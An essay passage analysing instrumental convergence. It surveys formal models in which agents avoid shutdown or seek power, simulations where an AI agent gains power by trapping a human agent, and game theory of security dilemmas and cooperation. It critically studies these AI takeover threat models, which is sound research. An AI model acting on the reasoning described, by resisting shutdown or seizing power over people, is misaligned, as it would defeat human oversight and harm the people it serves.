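An agent must also be able to find the outcomes it is supposed to prefer. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rearranging the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that the tendency to seek power therefore grows with ability. They concede that the results are no cause for concern if an AI system is aligned with human interests or isn't retargetable.

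Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) took an approach that does not rely on permuting rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes their model as a world made up of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and this allocation determines what new resources it will have at the next step. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region can still have reason to strip it, if the region yields more resources than it takes to extract them. For example, a wire agent that doesn't care about a forest would use two barrels of fuel to clear it if it could trade the timber for five. This resembles Hobbes's point that riches are a means to further riches. But the conclusion depends on how the model lets resources grow, and on the agent not minding what happens to the forest.

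### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney thinks all these theorems assume too much about the environment and about how goals work, since most require rewards that add up over time. He works with finite decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events intervene, and each path ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out only the case where the agent is indifferent between them all. Tarsney calls this a random agent.

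A way of ranking positions in the tree can then be convergent to three degrees:

- **Weakly:** a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower.
- **Strictly:** it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- **Absolutely:** it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Tarsney measures power by the lotteries a position makes available, where a lottery is a probability for each outcome. He compares four measures:

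| Measure | Position X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others | strict |
| Interiority | X offers all of Y's lotteries and everything close to them | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | the same as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | the same as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | strict |

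With inclusion, an agent can't do worse by choosing X, because it could still do whatever it would have done at Y, and for some goals it does better. With interiority, it always does better, because it can take whatever lottery it would have picked at Y and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will therefore accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get from Y to X.

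Tarsney uses these measures to support several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, the options it has if it survives include the only one it has if it is destroyed. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources come closest to interiority, since they make an agent better at pursuing any goal, although Tarsney admits that this is quite an idealisation.

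These comparisons assume that nobody else responds to the agent's position. In Heller and Winter's model, players did better when others could see that they didn't distinguish between two games, so acquiring free information would have made them worse off.

Inclusion and interiority can seldom rank real options, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. The branches in the 3/4 example lead to different outcomes, so neither includes the other. Permuted inclusion can rank them by relabelling the outcomes, but it is at most weakly convergent. Tarsney shows why with an example that has three outcomes. Going up gives a lottery with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the "up" lottery into the first "down" lottery, so going down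 gives more power by this measure. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it has the opposite preference, so the two choices are equally likely despite the extra option.

It would be convenient to have a single measure that ranks every pair of positions. Tarsney proves that no such measure can be even weakly convergent. With four outcomes, his proof uses these two positions:

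- **Remove:** the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three have a probability of 1/3 each.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

Some agents are easy to please and assign a utility of 1 to every outcome but one. Others are hard to please, assigning 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest.

| | Remove | Boost |
|---|---|---|
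| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent will almost certainly choose to remove an outcome if nearly all agents are easy to please, and to boost one if nearly all are hard to please. Neither population favors any of the four outcomes overall. An observer who doesn't know which outcomes an agent prefers therefore can't predict its choice without knowing something about the shape of its preferences, such as how easy it is to please. Rawls faced a related difficulty when he needed an index to compare people who had more of one primary good and less of another.

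### Goals that come from training

So far, the agents' goals have been drawn at random, with no outcome favoured. Real agents get their goals from evolution, upbringing or training, and designers try to give AI systems goals that suit people. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest it may still be hard to specify a reward function that avoids bad incentives.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function chosen at random from all those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training.

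Suppose the agent could carry on by going to some new state and staying there. With δ = 0.9, the reward for that state counts ten times and the reward for shutting down counts once, so shutting down can be optimal only if its reward is at least ten times as large. In that case, swapping the two rewards makes carrying on the better choice. The swap doesn't affect what was optimal in training, because neither state occurred there. If there are n states the agent can keep returning to often enough, there are n such swaps, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training. With three states, this is again 3/4.

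Krakovna and Kramar assume, among other simplifications, non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a randomly chosen goal. Their argument depends mostly on the random choice of goal. If every assignment of rewards to unseen states is equally likely, what an agent learns in training has no bearing on how it values new situations. The no-free-lunch theorem rests on a similar assumption, that observed cases are no evidence about unobserved ones. In practice, learning is useful because new cases tend to resemble old ones, and an agent's values may generalise in the same way.

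Thorstad makes a version of this point against Turner and colleagues. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could also rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most permutations of that person's values would favour one of the crimes. But people acquire their values through upbringing and moral learning, not random shuffling, so the permutations don't show that the person was lucky to end up with decent values. Similarly, a well-trained AI system may prefer shutdown to harming people even if there are countless ways to harm them. Permutations alone therefore can't establish how likely a dangerous goal is, though whether training reliably prevents one remains an open question.

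Experiments bear more on how training shapes goals than on the theorems. Krakovna and Kramar describe one in which Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Thorstad cites another agent that learned to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. He considers such mistakes less likely in language models, which have learned from text about nearly everything. He asked GPT-4o, which he notes was far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research, and gave moral reasons. The games show that a trained agent can treat a sub-goal as the goal, but they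 didn't offer the agent a way to gain power. GPT-4o's answers show that it understood why a plan would be wrong, which is weaker evidence about how it would act.

### How much an agent would give up for power

An agent may have some reason to seek power without seeking much of it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires unchanged, and keeping options open, but he doesn't conclude that agents have a general drive towards power.

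The bias against chance may be the least obvious. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, toss a coin between B and C, or toss a coin between D and E. If the five utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, A is the best choice for 38% of agents and each coin toss is best for 31%. A coin toss averages two utilities, so it is less likely than A to be the best or the worst option.

The bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This seems right for goals that fade, but it is less convincing when an agent can foresee the change and prevent it. If the wire agent were offered a pill that would make it want orchards instead, it would still want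 wire when deciding whether to take the pill, and it would expect to make less wire afterwards if it did.

Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might remove some of an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. A bias towards keeping options open is also not a bias towards keeping as many as possible. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Gallow adds that one can always define power so that it is bound to be useful, but that the thesis then becomes uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his own results aren't empty, because they imply that agents will sometimes take risks or make sacrifices for power.

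Thorstad focuses on how far agents would go to gain power, because the argument that AI systems threaten human survival requires many agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few rob banks and fewer still try to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor because they may also care at least a little about people elsewhere.

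Tarsney answers that the prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change. This avoids the difficulty of ranking positions, since near-absolute power suits agents whether they are easy or hard to please. An agent might still turn it down if it already has good prospects, if the attempt would have serious downsides, or if it has an aversion to seeking power. Tarsney notes that such aversions would rule out absolute convergence, but thinks weaker kinds might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

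He leaves it to others to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when it might fail, but a simple case gives some idea. Suppose an agent can settle for the best of k safe outcomes, or try for power. With probability q it succeeds and can choose among n further outcomes. If it fails, it gets a utility of 0, the worst possible. If all the other utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the share of agents that make the attempt is

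qᵏ · n/(n + k).

With q = 1, k = 1 and n = 3, this is the original 3/4. However many outcomes success would bring within reach, the share can't exceed qᵏ:

| Chance of success | Limit with one safe outcome | Limit with three safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

The limits would be higher if failure were less disastrous, but they still show how much the prediction depends on the agent's circumstances. Whatever its goals, an agent will usually try for power if it is likely to succeed and has little to fall back on, but usually won't if its odds are long and it has several decent alternatives. Tarsney expects the thesis to reveal relatively little about AI systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power and pursuing it usually means taking great risks and giving up things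 like a quiet private life. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

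## When several agents seek the same thing: security and resources

Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V both wanted to rule Milan. Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), jokes that this put them in perfect agreement, since Francis could pledge that he wanted whatever Charles wanted. Kant was arguing against the idea that a moral law could rest on everyone's desire for happiness. Each person wants their own happiness, so one person's wishes fit with another's only by accident.

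Convergent sub-goals have the same ambiguity. Even if nearly every agent has a use for land, power and safety, each may want them for itself. Knowing what agents will seek is therefore not enough to predict whether they will fight over it or help each other get it.

### Rival and non-rival sub-goals

A sub-goal is rival if achieving it leaves less for other agents. Territory is rival, and so is anything that only one agent can control. Knowledge is usually non-rival. If the wire agent learns to predict floods, it loses nothing when the orchard agent learns to do so too. Common weights and measures become more useful as more people adopt them. Peace between two neighbours is non-rival in a stronger sense, because neither can have it unless the other does too.

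Including the agent's name in each goal makes the conflict clear. Francis and Charles would each describe his aim as ruling Milan, but "Francis rules Milan" and "Charles rules Milan" can't both be true.

Some sub-goals change type with the circumstances. Knowledge of an enemy's plans is worth less once the enemy knows you have it. Two traders may both want a common standard and still disagree over whose to adopt, like the concert-goers who want to go together but prefer different composers.

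Whether agents that seek the same resource come into conflict also depends on how they try to secure it. Two countries can both buy from a mine that only one of them can control. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Japan, which drove into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to secure its wartime supplies. If an international authority had been able to guarantee access to supplies, this motive would have disappeared.

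One agent's security may or may not come at another's expense. Someone who puts bars on the windows and avoids dark streets becomes safer without endangering anyone else. Britain made itself safer with a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be meant for attacking Britain. The British often overlooked that Germany's colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

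Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state can make itself safer also make other states less safe.

### How the wish for safety can lead to war

Hobbes describes the problem in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. He argues that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help from others. Everyone therefore has some hope of getting what they want, and two people who want something they can't both enjoy become enemies.

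Hobbes then adds a second cause of conflict, diffidence, which we would now call distrust. A person who has planted a field and built a house can expect others to come and take them, and perhaps to kill the owner. According to Hobbes, the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means overpowering other people until nobody else is strong enough to be a threat. People who fight from distrust want safety, while those who fight from competition want gain. His third cause is glory, the desire for reputation.

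Hobbes argues that even people who would be content with little have to expand, because *some* others enjoy conquest for its own sake and because nobody can survive for long "by standing only on their defence". Both premises are open to question. If everyone is known to be content with little, or if defence alone is enough to survive, the conclusion no longer follows.

John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) to explain how groups can compete for power even if none of them loves conquest. When groups live side by side with no authority above them, being unable to rule out an attack is enough to make each acquire power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst and acquire more power in turn. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, the process has no natural end.

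Kenneth Waltz made security central to his *Theory of International Politics* (1979). According to John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz's two basic assumptions are that states are the main actors, with no higher authority over them, and that their primary motive is survival. Waltz treats survival as a precondition for whatever else a state may want, which makes it a convergent sub-goal. He infers that a state will try to be somewhat more powerful than its potential rivals, because this gives it the best chance of surviving.

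All states can survive at once, but two states can't each be stronger than the other. Waltz's argument therefore leads to competition to the extent that a state needs superiority to survive. If a state needs only half an attacker's strength to defend itself, two equally strong states can both be safe.

### The threshold for restraint

Jervis compares the security dilemma to a stag hunt in which hunting the stag stands for disarming and chasing the hare stands for arming. Each state likes mutual disarmament best. Being the only one with arms comes second, an arms race comes third, and being the only one without arms is the worst outcome. With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier (R=4, T=3, P=2, S=0), suppose p is the probability that the other state restrains itself. Restraint is at least as good as arming if

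pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what a state loses by showing restraint when the other arms, and R − T is what it gains by showing restraint when the other does too. Here they are 2 and 1, so the threshold is 2/3, as it was for the two hunters. Two states that both prefer mutual disarmament to every other outcome will still arm if each puts the probability that the other will show restraint at 60%.

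Jervis lists several kinds of change that make cooperation more likely. In this example, changing any one payoff by a single point has the same effect:

| Change | What might cause it | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2/3 |
| S rises from 0 to 1 | better defences against surprise attack | 1/2 |
| T falls from 3 to 2 | less to gain from an unarmed neighbour | 1/2 |
| R rises from 4 to 5 | more trade in peacetime | 1/2 |
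| P falls from 2 to 1 | more destructive wars | 1/2 |

Better defences may well change two payoffs at once. If they raise S to 1 for the state that shows restraint and lower T to 2 for the state that tries to exploit it, the threshold falls to 1/3. If they raise S to 2, restraint is never worse than arming, so the state no longer needs to trust its neighbour.

Jervis thinks fear of a low S drives the dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the hare even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. With S at −4, for example, the threshold rises to 6/7. States are usually in a better position than Hobbes's individuals because they are harder to destroy.

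A state that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what the other does, so it moves second instead of simultaneously. In the stag hunt, the second player does best to copy the first, getting 4 rather than 3 after restraint and 2 rather than 0 after arming. "Cooperate if the other cooperates" is therefore in its interest even without a promise or further rounds, and a first player who knows this will choose restraint. Moving second doesn't help in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the second player defects whatever the first does.

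Jervis illustrates the difference with Britain and Austria, which both wanted security after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could stay secure without threatening others and wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so if it waited that long it might be too late. It had to threaten other countries to be secure, and it claimed a right to interfere in their internal affairs, which Britain rejected.

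A state can also be safe because it is much stronger than everyone else. This kind of safety helps cooperation less, because such a state may have little to fear if cooperation breaks down, and weaker states will arm against it. According to Jervis, the best combination is for states to lose little if another cheats them (a high S) but a lot if cooperation collapses (a low P).

### Whether defence works and whether it looks like defence

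Two variables determine how severe Jervis's dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which covers both the cost of weapons and the value of striking first.

The cost of weapons matters most in an arms race. Suppose each of two states wants 10 units of arms for general purposes, plus r units for every unit the other has. If defence has the advantage, r is less than 1. With r = 0.5, both are satisfied with 20 units each. If one state becomes more nervous and adds 8 units, the other adds 4, the first adds 2, and so on, until the first has added about 10.7 and the second about 5.3. With r = 1.2 and the same aims, the successive additions are 8, 9.6, 11.5, 13.8 and so on without limit. This simple model is related to Lewis Richardson's theory of arms races, which Jervis thinks fits the years before the First World War well.

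Whether it helps to strike first matters most in a crisis. If the side that attacks first is likely to win, even a state that wants no war has a reason to start one as soon as it thinks war is coming. If attacking first wastes troops, the same state will stay behind its fortifications, and its neighbours can do the same.

Jervis's other variable is whether a state can arm for defence in a way that is no use for attack. Fortifications and fixed guns can't occupy a neighbour's land. Russia's different railway gauge made the country harder to invade without threatening anyone. When such measures are available and effective, states can become safer without making others less safe. Together, the two variables give four possible worlds:

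| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but peaceful states may find policies that suit them all |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most periods in history come closest to the top right. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, because its leaders expected a short war with few losses that would favour whoever moved first. But trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that the early twentieth century would have belonged in the bottom right if decision-makers had understood their own weapons. States act on the payoffs they believe they face, so a mistake about technology can turn a fairly safe game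 into a dangerous one.

Even Jervis finds the classification hard to apply. He places those years in the bottom row but writes that, for most of 1871 to 1914, nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe. He acknowledges that his theory can't easily explain how the same powers avoided war in several earlier crises. His historical cases show how the dilemma might work, but they are not a systematic test of how often it causes wars.

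Nuclear weapons partly reverse the usual meanings of attack and defence. If neither side can protect its cities, a missile that can hit only cities is useful for little except retaliation, so it counts as defensive. A shield over one's own cities counts as offensive, because it would let a state attack without fearing retaliation. Submarine-based missiles can't easily destroy the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without giving the other a military reason to build more. Jervis notes that this no longer holds if leaders think that having more missiles wins political disputes or that a limited nuclear war is possible.

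### Agents that want more than security

So far, the states in the stag hunt have preferred mutual restraint to every other outcome, but some states would rather expand. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to keep its advantage and adopted a relaxed military posture. Jervis thinks both sides could have felt secure behind their fortifications if Germany had been content with its position. Germany was not content, and it looked for ways to break through the fortifications.

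The threshold shows roughly how many expansionists it takes to spoil cooperation among the rest. Suppose a share q of states always arm, and nobody can tell which they are. If all the others show restraint, a state meets a restrained state with probability 1 − q, so with the original payoffs restraint is worthwhile only if q is at most 1/3. With S raised to 1, q can be as high as 1/2. Hobbes argued that "some" lovers of conquest are enough to make everyone expand, but he also assumed that defence would fail, which corresponds to a very low S.

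Two peaceful states may both arm even if each thinks the other is probably peaceful. Suppose A is certain that B wants only security, but B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is an expansionist. B will arm, since its 60% confidence that A is peaceful is below the required 2/3. If A knows about B's suspicion, A should arm too, and B will take this as evidence that its suspicion was right.

To escape this, a peaceful state has to do something that an expansionist would be less likely to do. Suppose B initially thinks that A is equally likely to be peaceful or expansionist, and that only a peaceful A will show restraint. B then sees A adopt a purely defensive posture, as 90% of peaceful states would.

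| Share of expansionists who would do the same | B's new probability that A is peaceful | Does B restrain itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | yes |
| 60% | 60% | no |

A signal is more informative the more an expansionist would give up by sending it. Building fortifications is a weak signal, because an aggressor can use them to protect one frontier while attacking across another. Hitler, for example, built a line of forts, and in 1936 his foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would change their policies once France could no longer enter Germany. Giving up heavy tanks or mobile artillery is a better signal, because an aggressor needs them to break through fortifications.

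States do draw such inferences. At a naval conference in 1930, the United States wanted to limit Japan to 60% of the American number of heavy cruisers, while Japan wanted 70%. A Japanese spokesman argued that the lower limit would leave America able to attack, so the Japanese public would suspect America of wanting that ability. Jervis warns that these inferences are often wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. A state that regards its own arms as plainly defensive will take a neighbour's response to them as a sign of hostility.

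A signal can also go out of date, since leaders change their minds and their successors may have other aims. Peaceful states still benefit from being able to see what others are building, because offensive weapons take time to acquire, which gives neighbours time to prepare.

### Measuring the power of two agents

It is hard to vary states' goals in international politics and see what happens, but Edouard Harris and Simon Suo did this with simulated agents. Turner and colleagues had devised a measure of a single agent's power that averages its prospects over many possible goals. Harris and Suo extended this measure to two agents in a series of online posts that ends with Harris and Suo (2022), *Instrumental convergence*.

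One of their agents, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, for a powerful AI system that learns much faster. Both move around a grid, and the procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent. The two can be identical, unrelated or partly related.
2. Train H to act optimally while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and train A to act optimally against it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions. The power of each agent in a given state is its average future reward, rescaled as in the original measure.

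A state here is a pair of positions, one for each agent. Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' powers across all states. The correlation is 1 if the states that are best for one agent are also best for the other, and −1 if the agents' powers are exactly opposed.

On a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the agents' powers was 1 when their reward functions were identical. H had more power when A was in the middle of the grid, where A had the most options. H even had slightly more power with A in the middle and H in a corner than with the positions reversed. With unrelated reward functions, the correlation was about −0.5, and H had less power the more options A had. The correlation between their powers rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. Unrelated final goals thus led to opposed interests in who had power,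 a pattern Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

Harris and Suo found the same pattern in a maze of 31 cells. They then barred the agents from occupying the same cell, which they expected to matter because one agent could now block the other. The result depended on how far ahead the agents planned. Short-sighted agents both lost power when next to each other, which gave both a reason to keep apart and made their interests less opposed. The interests of far-sighted agents became more opposed, and A had the most power when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to shut it in. As Harris and Suo raised the discount factor, the advantage of blocking the corridor appeared fairly suddenly.

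Much of the conflict arises because rewards belong to pairs of positions. Whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards even if H stays where it is, so both agents are trying to steer the same joint state. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and they could pass through each other, neither one's power would depend on where the other was, and the correlation would be zero. The results therefore apply best to agents that all have a stake in how the same world turns out, such as two that want to use one hillside differently, and less well to agents that could leave each other alone.

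The order of training also favours A. H never learns that A has stopped moving at random, so it can't learn to retaliate or bargain, and none of the conditional strategies described earlier can develop. Harris and Suo chose this arrangement to represent an AI system that learns much faster than people, so it is a poor model of two roughly equal rivals. They describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, which are a small selection from hundreds of experiments.

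Their comparison of short-sighted and far-sighted agents gives reason to doubt a simple rule that unrelated goals lead to conflict, since a single change to the environment pushed the results in opposite directions. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that alignment among several AI systems depends heavily on the social environment in which they interact.

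### What a diverse group could agree to pursue

An online essay, *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, argues instead that large and diverse groups of agents should end up pursuing convergent sub-goals together. Agents whose goals differ but don't conflict have a reason to cooperate on any sub-goal they share. As the number of agents grows and their goals become more varied, fewer sub-goals are useful to all of them, and those that remain are very general.

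The essay has no formal model, but a small calculation shows how the selection might work. Suppose each agent independently has a 50% chance of finding a specialised sub-goal useful and a 95% chance of finding a general one useful. In a group of ten, the chance that the specialised sub-goal is useful to everyone is about 0.1%, compared with 60% for the general one. In a group of fifty, even the general one has only an 8% chance of being useful to everyone. A large group may have to settle for sub-goals that suit most of its members.

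The essay also predicts that such groups will prefer things they can share freely. Money has to be split, so a larger group means a smaller share for each member. Better communication helps everyone at once, and so might administrator credentials for a computer system that all the agents use. The credentials are a less convincing example because, although a password is easy to copy, anyone who has it may be able to lock the others out and control the system alone.

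Wanting the same non-rival good doesn't guarantee that anyone will provide it. Suppose a flood bank costs 3 to build and is worth 2 each to the wire agent and the orchard agent. If they split the cost, each gains 0.5. If one pays alone, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma (T=2, R=0.5, P=0, S=−1), even though the flood bank protects both equally well.

The essay assumes that the agents' goals don't conflict, and describes one version of the thesis as probably trivial and another as probably empirically false. One reader offered the film *Highlander* as a counterexample, in which immortals fight because they all want power over all mankind and only one can have it. The reader also suggested that people may cooperate only because each can achieve so little alone.

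If that is right, much depends on what an agent could gain by taking over. In the earlier example, the wire agent gets 3 tonnes of wire when both agents hand over their land. If it seized its neighbour's mine and kept its own hillside, it would get 4. An agent that cares only about wire would therefore rather seize the mine than cooperate, unless it would lose more than a tonne a round by conquering and guarding it.

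## When agents with unrelated goals gain by cooperating

If the wire agent can't seize its neighbour's mine at a profit, the two agents face their original game, with T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Neither cares what the other wants, but if they will meet again, each benefits from a partner who returns cooperation, and so has a reason to be an agent that others will cooperate with. Almost any final goal could give an agent that reason, so conditional cooperation might be a convergent sub-goal, like land or safety.

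### How patient an agent has to be

Suppose both players use grim trigger, so that one defection ends cooperation for good. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, for a discounted total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs of T=5, R=3 and P=1, the threshold is 1/2. For the wire and orchard agents, whose T is 4, it is 1/3.

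An agent's final goals affect its threshold through the payoffs. An agent whose goals make exploitation worth 9 instead of 5 has a threshold of 3/4. An agent that needs four tonnes of wire from a single round, and has no use for less, gets nothing of value from either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Its threshold is 1, so no amount of patience would make it cooperate. δ also depends partly on the agent's goals. If an agent gives the next round 90% of the weight of this one, and there is an even chance of a next round, its δ is 0.45.

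A rough calculation shows how many goals would favour cooperation. Suppose the gain from cheating, T − R, and the loss when cooperation collapses, R − P, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Against a partner who uses grim trigger, these shares of agents would keep cooperating:

| δ | One agent | Both of two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 69% |
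| 0.9 | 94% | 89% |

An agent doesn't need to be confident that its partner will cooperate before it tries cooperating. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, tit for tat earns 30 against another tit-for-tat player, while constant defection earns 14. Against a constant defector, tit for tat earns 9 and constant defection earns 10. Tit for tat is the better choice of the two if there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that the partner is also playing it. With δ = 0.6, the chance has to be more than one-half.

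Conditional cooperation therefore looks like a convergent sub-goal for patient agents, but its value depends more on how other agents behave than the value of holding on to resources does. The wire agent can use land whatever its neighbour does, but it gains nothing from being ready to reciprocate if the other agents always defect.

The best pattern of cooperation also depends on the payoffs. If T is 9 for both players, they average 4.5 each by taking turns defecting, compared with 3 from steady cooperation. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now and 9 in the next round, while refusing would earn 1 in this and every later round. Accepting the 0 is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/8. Raising T therefore makes turn-taking easy to sustain, even though it makes steady cooperation harder.

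### What the folk theorem leaves open

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published it. For any pair of average payoffs that two players could reach together and that gives each more than their security level, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs if the players are patient enough. As in Littman and Stone's method, each player supports the equilibrium by threatening to hold the other to their security level if the other departs from the agreed moves.

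The folk theorem covers far more than steady cooperation. In the usual prisoner's dilemma the security level is 1. Suppose one player cooperates in every round, while the other cooperates in two rounds out of five and defects in the other three. The first averages 1.2 and the second 4.2. With δ = 0.99, neither gains by departing from the pattern, since even the exploited player would fall from 1.2 to 1. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The theorem shows that patient agents with unrelated goals *can* cooperate, but it can't be used to predict whether they will, or on what terms.

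These equilibria depend on a threat of permanent retaliation, but after a breakdown both players would gain by cooperating again, because they would get 3 a round instead of 1. If they expect to do that, the threat no longer deters anyone.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes dealt with the temptation to cheat in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, where he argues against a character he calls the Foole, who thinks there is no such thing as justice. The Foole argues that everyone has to look after their own preservation and contentment, so it can't be against reason to break a covenant when doing so brings a benefit. His argument is strongest when the benefit puts a person beyond the power of everyone else, as when an heir kills his father to gain a crown.

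Hobbes doesn't count promises as covenants where neither side has any security that the other will perform, so there is no covenant to break. The Foole's challenge therefore matters only if a power exists that can make people perform, or if the other party has already performed. In the second case, the Foole is the second player in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. The first player has cooperated, and the Foole can now get 5 by defecting or 3 by cooperating.

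He replies that an act that can be expected to lead to one's own destruction doesn't become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. Nobody can survive a state of war without allies, he argues, and someone who breaks a covenant, and so shows that he thinks this is reasonable, can join or stay in an alliance only through the other members' mistakes. He can't reasonably rely on those mistakes, so the breach was unreasonable even if he gets away with it.

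This works well against someone who breaks faith openly. Hobbes writes, however, that the Foole denies justice in his heart and only "sometimes also with his tongue", and a silent Foole can treat other people's mistakes as a matter of probability. Suppose a breach becomes known with probability d, and then costs the cheat all future cooperation. Keeping the covenant is at least as good if

T − R ≤ dδ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

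With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, cheating gains 2 and risks losing 18, so the chance of exposure has to be at least 1 in 9 to remove the advantage of cheating. If T is 9, the chance has to be at least 1 in 3. Hobbes's conclusion holds wherever exposure is reasonably likely, but he claims it for every breach.

Hobbes's other laws of nature resemble a conditional strategy more forgiving than grim trigger. They require people to pardon those who repent and give security for the future, and to punish only for the good that will follow. He also rejects breaking faith with heretics or with people who break their own covenants. He argues that if a person's fault is serious enough to release others from an agreement, it should have stopped those others from making it. On this view, people should set their conditions when they choose a partner.

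Hobbes offers a way to choose among the folk theorem's many outcomes. He says people should share what they can't divide and, if they can't share it either, draw lots for the whole or for who uses it first.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on future punishment. His argument goes roughly as follows:

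1. A rational agent maximises its expected utility. Its goals can be anything, and it need not care about other agents.
2. Agents who maximise in every separate choice will break their agreements in a prisoner's dilemma. They get P when they could have had R.
3. An agent could instead be disposed to keep fair and mutually beneficial agreements with those it expects to keep them too. Gauthier calls such an agent a constrained maximiser, and one who maximises in every choice a straightforward maximiser.
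4. Agents are "translucent", which means that others can often tell what their dispositions are, though not always.
5. Constrained maximisers can therefore enter agreements from which others exclude straightforward maximisers. If recognition is reliable enough, they do better overall.
6. It is rational to have the disposition that does better.
7. An act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have.

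If this is right, it is rational to keep an agreement even when an agent would gain more by breaking it. A straightforward maximiser might well play tit for tat in a repeated game, but it would defect in a round it knows is the last. A constrained maximiser cooperates in that round too if it expects the other player to cooperate.

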